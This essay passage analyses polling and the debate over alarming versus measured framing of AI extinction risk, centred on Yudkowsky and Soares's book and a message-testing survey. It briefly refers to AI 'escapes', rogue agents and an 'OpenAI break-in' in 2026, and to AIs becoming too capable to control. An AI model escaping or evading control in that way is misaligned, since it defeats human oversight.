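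Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out that September, so it cannot explain a rise that had already begun. Americans were also becoming more pessimistic about AI generally. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

The months just after publication are the most useful for judging the book's effect, because they came before the escapes of summer 2026. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, about the same share as had been concerned about AI the previous June. The two questions are not interchangeable, but anyone worried about AI should also have been worried about "a technology". People do not always answer polls so logically, but if the book and its publicity had caused a large jump in public fear, some sign of it should have appeared in this figure.

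YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by about September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. This gap looks fairly new. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Nothing in the book's argument should appeal to only one party, so the split suggests that people took their views from politicians and the news, though the book may simply have had more readers on the left.

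That same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The pollsters linked their survey to recent warnings about rogue AI agents. They asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, a milder question than YouGov's, so the 73% does not mean concern had nearly doubled. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also linked public worry to a week of warnings about the technology.

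The events of 2026 make it impossible to credit the book with any of this, because a national poll cannot separate the book's effect from that of the news. Americans lived through the OpenAI break-in and the warnings that followed whether or not they had heard of Yudkowsky and Soares, and no comparable group encountered the book but not the news. Someone who had heard Soares interviewed in 2025 may also have taken the break-in more seriously, and the break-in may have led others to the book.

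Americans had also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. This rise came before the summer's escapes, and none of the four books is mainly about jobs. Whatever made people more negative about AI in general could also have raised their fear of extinction.

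Advocates need salience as well as belief, meaning that people must rank the issue high among the problems they care about, and the salience of AI was very low. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all respondents, left AI out of their top two. A single poll cannot show whether the book had raised the 6% figure. But a book that persuaded many more people that the danger was real could still leave most of them voting on other issues.

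## The dispute over alarming and measured framing

People who want the public to take extinction risk more seriously disagree about how to describe it. Yudkowsky and Soares use alarming framing, which presents extinction as the expected outcome and demands a halt. Russell's calmer book uses measured framing, which presents the danger as a serious but uncertain problem that research and policy can reduce. Some campaigners would rather lead with near-term harms than with extinction, because people can already see or easily picture harms such as lost jobs or damage to children.

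### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are blunt

Yudkowsky and Soares believe the claim in their book's title, and they think hiding that belief would backfire. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares answers people who want him to talk about job losses or bioterrorism instead. He argues that listeners notice when someone presses a point he privately considers secondary, because the argument never quite makes sense. He adds that winning such an argument wouldn't help much, since a law against deepfakes would leave companies free to build superintelligence. He also doubts there is time to start people on familiar problems and lead them gradually to the hardest one.

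He thinks politicians are readier for the subject than advocates assume. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a post from three months before the book came out, he describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years. The story illustrates advocates' timidity, but because the official already held this view, it doesn't show that speaking plainly persuades people who disagree.

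Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that Soares describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares thought the bill was too mild. In his view, politicians took it for ordinary industry regulation because anyone who expected human extinction would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the episode is consistent with both views and so doesn't show which is right.

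He considers the advance praise for the book better evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Economists, scientists and entertainers they reached through weak personal connections also responded well. But few celebrities replied to their cold emails, most people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not yet do so in public.

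Some endorsers stopped short of the title's claim. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he doubted current AI development would lead to extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended the book as an account of risks that AI "could pose". So serious people could respect a blunt book without sharing its certainty. Nobody knows whether a milder book would have received more or fewer endorsements.

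### What the critics think bluntness costs

Part of the dispute comes from disagreement about how likely an AI takeover is. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thinks the risk is high but not extremely high, for example between 1% and 40%. He would mislead people if he wrote a book with Yudkowsky and Soares's title, as they would if they wrote his. Soares's point about honesty therefore counts against people who share his near-certainty but talk about deepfakes instead, not against people who are less sure.

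MacAskill wrote a short, disappointed review of the book, and later explained it in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He worries that if readers come to think only a decades-long global ban can save them, they may give up, or neglect smaller measures that would each reduce the risk a little. He had once tried to interest a very rich person who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because this person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was largely responsible. This is a single anecdote, and it concerns an article rather than the book. MacAskill is agnostic about whether Yudkowsky and Soares do more good than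 harm by spreading their message.

The same exchange showed that measured framing can lead readers to underestimate how worried a writer is. MacAskill's review had called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger took him to be fairly content with how things were going and thought the phrase might be a polite way of describing a 1-in-10,000 chance. MacAskill had some sympathy with the complaint that his review hid how worried he was, though another participant thought Bensinger had read it unfairly. Casual readers could probably misjudge a measured writer just as badly, since Bensinger works on this subject for a living.

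In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier objects to the idea that anything that makes people worry about AI must be useful. She worries about superintelligence herself, but she thinks the details of the danger determine which policies make sense. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This follows fairly naturally if one AI will suddenly become too capable for anyone to control. If several AIs instead become more capable over several years, people will have many chances to catch them misbehaving, and research on today's systems is worth doing. In that case, a reader persuaded by the book could support the wrong policy.

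*Asterisk*'s readers mostly know these debates already, and Collier says she can't guess whether newcomers will find the book convincing. A forum post called *I enjoyed most of IABIED* shares many of her doubts but reaches the opposite verdict. The post rejects the book's thesis and recommendations, but still favors giving the book to lay readers, on the grounds that its first two parts explain the basic danger better than anything else available. Which verdict is right depends on whether newcomers take away a general worry or a specific demand, which an expert can't find out by reading the book.

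The book's confidence also creates a credibility problem. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) points out that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, and that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. But readers who can't assess the technical argument can reasonably go by the author's record.

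In *Book review*, a post on his environmental blog, Williams (2026) gives a rare account of how the book struck someone outside the field. He left a free copy unread because the title seemed so hyperbolic, and eventually opened it because he kept seeing it mentioned and people he respected thought it worth reading. He found it brisk and entertaining, and learned things about machine learning from it. But he disliked its "cocksure confidence", did not see why a superintelligence would want to consume everything, and thought the authors had few useful suggestions for curbing AI research. He already saw good reasons to slow AI down, and feared that talk of universal annihilation would make that conversation harder. The title nearly put off a sympathetic reader, though it may also have helped keep people talking about the book until he read it.

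Reviewers disagree about the book's tone. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book ought to be a wake-up call but called it "a chore to read". Soares asks people to be courageous in what they say, but he doesn't defend arrogance, and he accepts that a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. Stating the same grim conclusion in a friendlier voice would remove much of the criticism of the book's tone, but Collier's and MacAskill's objections would remain.

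### The Seismic message test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that extinction is a poor theme for a campaign. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI. To learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction risk.

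They used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most compelling and the least compelling. Every message therefore appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as least compelling from the number of times they chose it as most compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose ten people see the same four messages:

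| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

The method stops people from rating everything highly, a common problem with ordinary scales. But the scores always add up to zero, so at least one has to be negative. The table could look the same whether all four messages made all ten people want to sign a petition or none of the messages made anyone want to.

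In the real survey, jobs came first and children second. The messages about children also varied the least in how well they did. Extinction risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This suggests people will respond to messages about some catastrophes, perhaps those they can already picture.

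The survey tested only three messages per theme, so one poorly scoring message can lower a theme's average a lot. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, and without that message the theme averaged about zero. Other messages about extinction might have scored better or worse than the three in the survey.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that "existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test shows only that three sentences about extinction were less compelling than sentences about jobs and children. They did not measure whether the sentences changed anyone's beliefs or led anyone to act. In their focus groups, people worried a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected this to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore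 produce fewer petitions than its score suggests. The findings also may not apply to books, which have more room than a slogan to make an unfamiliar danger vivid, as the Sable chapters try to do.

The test also came from people who already had a strategy in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously, but they want to build public pressure over near-term harms and use it to win rules, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, that would also help with larger dangers. They admit that such a campaign could get no further than parental controls for chatbots. This is close to the approach that Soares calls dishonest, though a campaigner who sincerely cares about both children and extinction isn't lying by campaigning about children first.

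Seismic's 2025 survey, in which extinction came last, is also a poor guide to how people would rank the risks today. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. They note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings, then rose in August 2025, along with searches about AI and suicide, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old. By the same reasoning, the OpenAI break-in of July 2026 should have made loss of control much easier to picture. Extinction might still come last if Seismic repeated the survey. AI Impacts's earlier poll gives the ranking some independent support, since its respondents were also moved more by familiar human processes than by hostile machines.

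### Whether people recoil from reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly with terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death defend their existing worldview and push the reminder away. They suggest that a message as stark as the 2025 book's title triggers this defence, and that many people may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

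The theory has not held up well in other settings either. In one well-known experiment, Americans who had reflected on their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, repeated the experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. It found little or no such effect, even in the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, reviewed more than 600 studies of the theory and concluded that some of the effects are real, but that most of the studies were too small and many of the findings may be spurious. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) reanalysed their data and could not rule out that all the positive results were flukes.

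Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found support across 22 laboratories for one part of the theory, that writing about one's own death brings death-related words to mind. But people can think about death without rejecting what they have just read. In the Harvard survey, many more people raised their estimates of extinction risk than lowered them after an hour on the subject. Some readers surely recoil from the book's title, as Williams did, but he objected to what he saw as exaggeration and did not mention any fear of dying.

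### Whether extinction talk distracts from near-term harms

People who care most about the harm AI is already doing also object to alarming framing. They argue that public attention to extinction takes attention away from bias, misinformation and job losses. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it.

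Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments on 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not differ between groups.

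The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's ability to cause such a disaster 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. Their concern about present harms did not fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms, though this effect was weaker in the third.

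One result did suggest that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of comparisons. In the larger third experiment, answers to the same question differed slightly in the opposite direction, by an amount small enough to be due to chance. The idea that talk of extinction crowds out other worries therefore has little support, at least over the few minutes of a survey.

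These experiments also help interpret the Seismic result. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms were much more likely than extinction, just as Seismic's respondents found messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction. But headlines about extinction still made Hoes and Gilardi's participants more concerned about it, so a theme can rank last and still change some minds.

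Institutions may work differently from individuals, who can worry more about everything at once, because a newspaper has one front page and a funder has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Popular books could matter here because they supply good stories. An academic quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make this kind of risk easy to talk about, but don't make it the greatest risk. Still, it is hard to show that such talk caused any particular shift in attention or money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment boom and the growth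 in fear.

### Whether the measured books did better

Russell's and Christian's books are hard to compare with the 2025 book because they differ from it in much more than tone. Russell had the authority of a textbook author, and Christian wrote largely about failures that had already happened. Both published before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation, and neither asked companies to stop. The books' best-known admirers do look different, since Microsoft's chief executive recommended Christian's book and a congressman held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But the head of a company investing heavily in AI would have good reason not to recommend a book that called for shutting that work down, however polite its tone.

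A closer comparison is between *Superintelligence* and MIRI's earlier writing, which Karnofsky thought much the same in substance. AI researchers took Bostrom's more careful book more seriously, which suggests that careful writing can persuade experts who would ignore blunt writing. But Bostrom's Oxford post may also have helped, as may the book's timing, since it appeared just as deep learning was making the subject seem less remote. Columnists still misread him despite his caution.

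Neither Scott Alexander's experiment nor Field's found a clear winner among the texts it compared. A better test would use one chapter by one author in four versions. Two versions would say that superintelligence will kill everyone and must be stopped, and the other two would say that it might kill everyone but that research and policy can reduce the danger. In each pair, one version would be brash and the other friendly, so that researchers could separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the tone. If the claim and the tone each changed readers' estimates of extinction risk by 3 percentage points, and those estimates varied as much as in the earlier calculation, about 2,200 readers would give an 80% chance of detecting each effect. Researchers could ask the same people a month later whether they had signed anything, given money or written to a politician.
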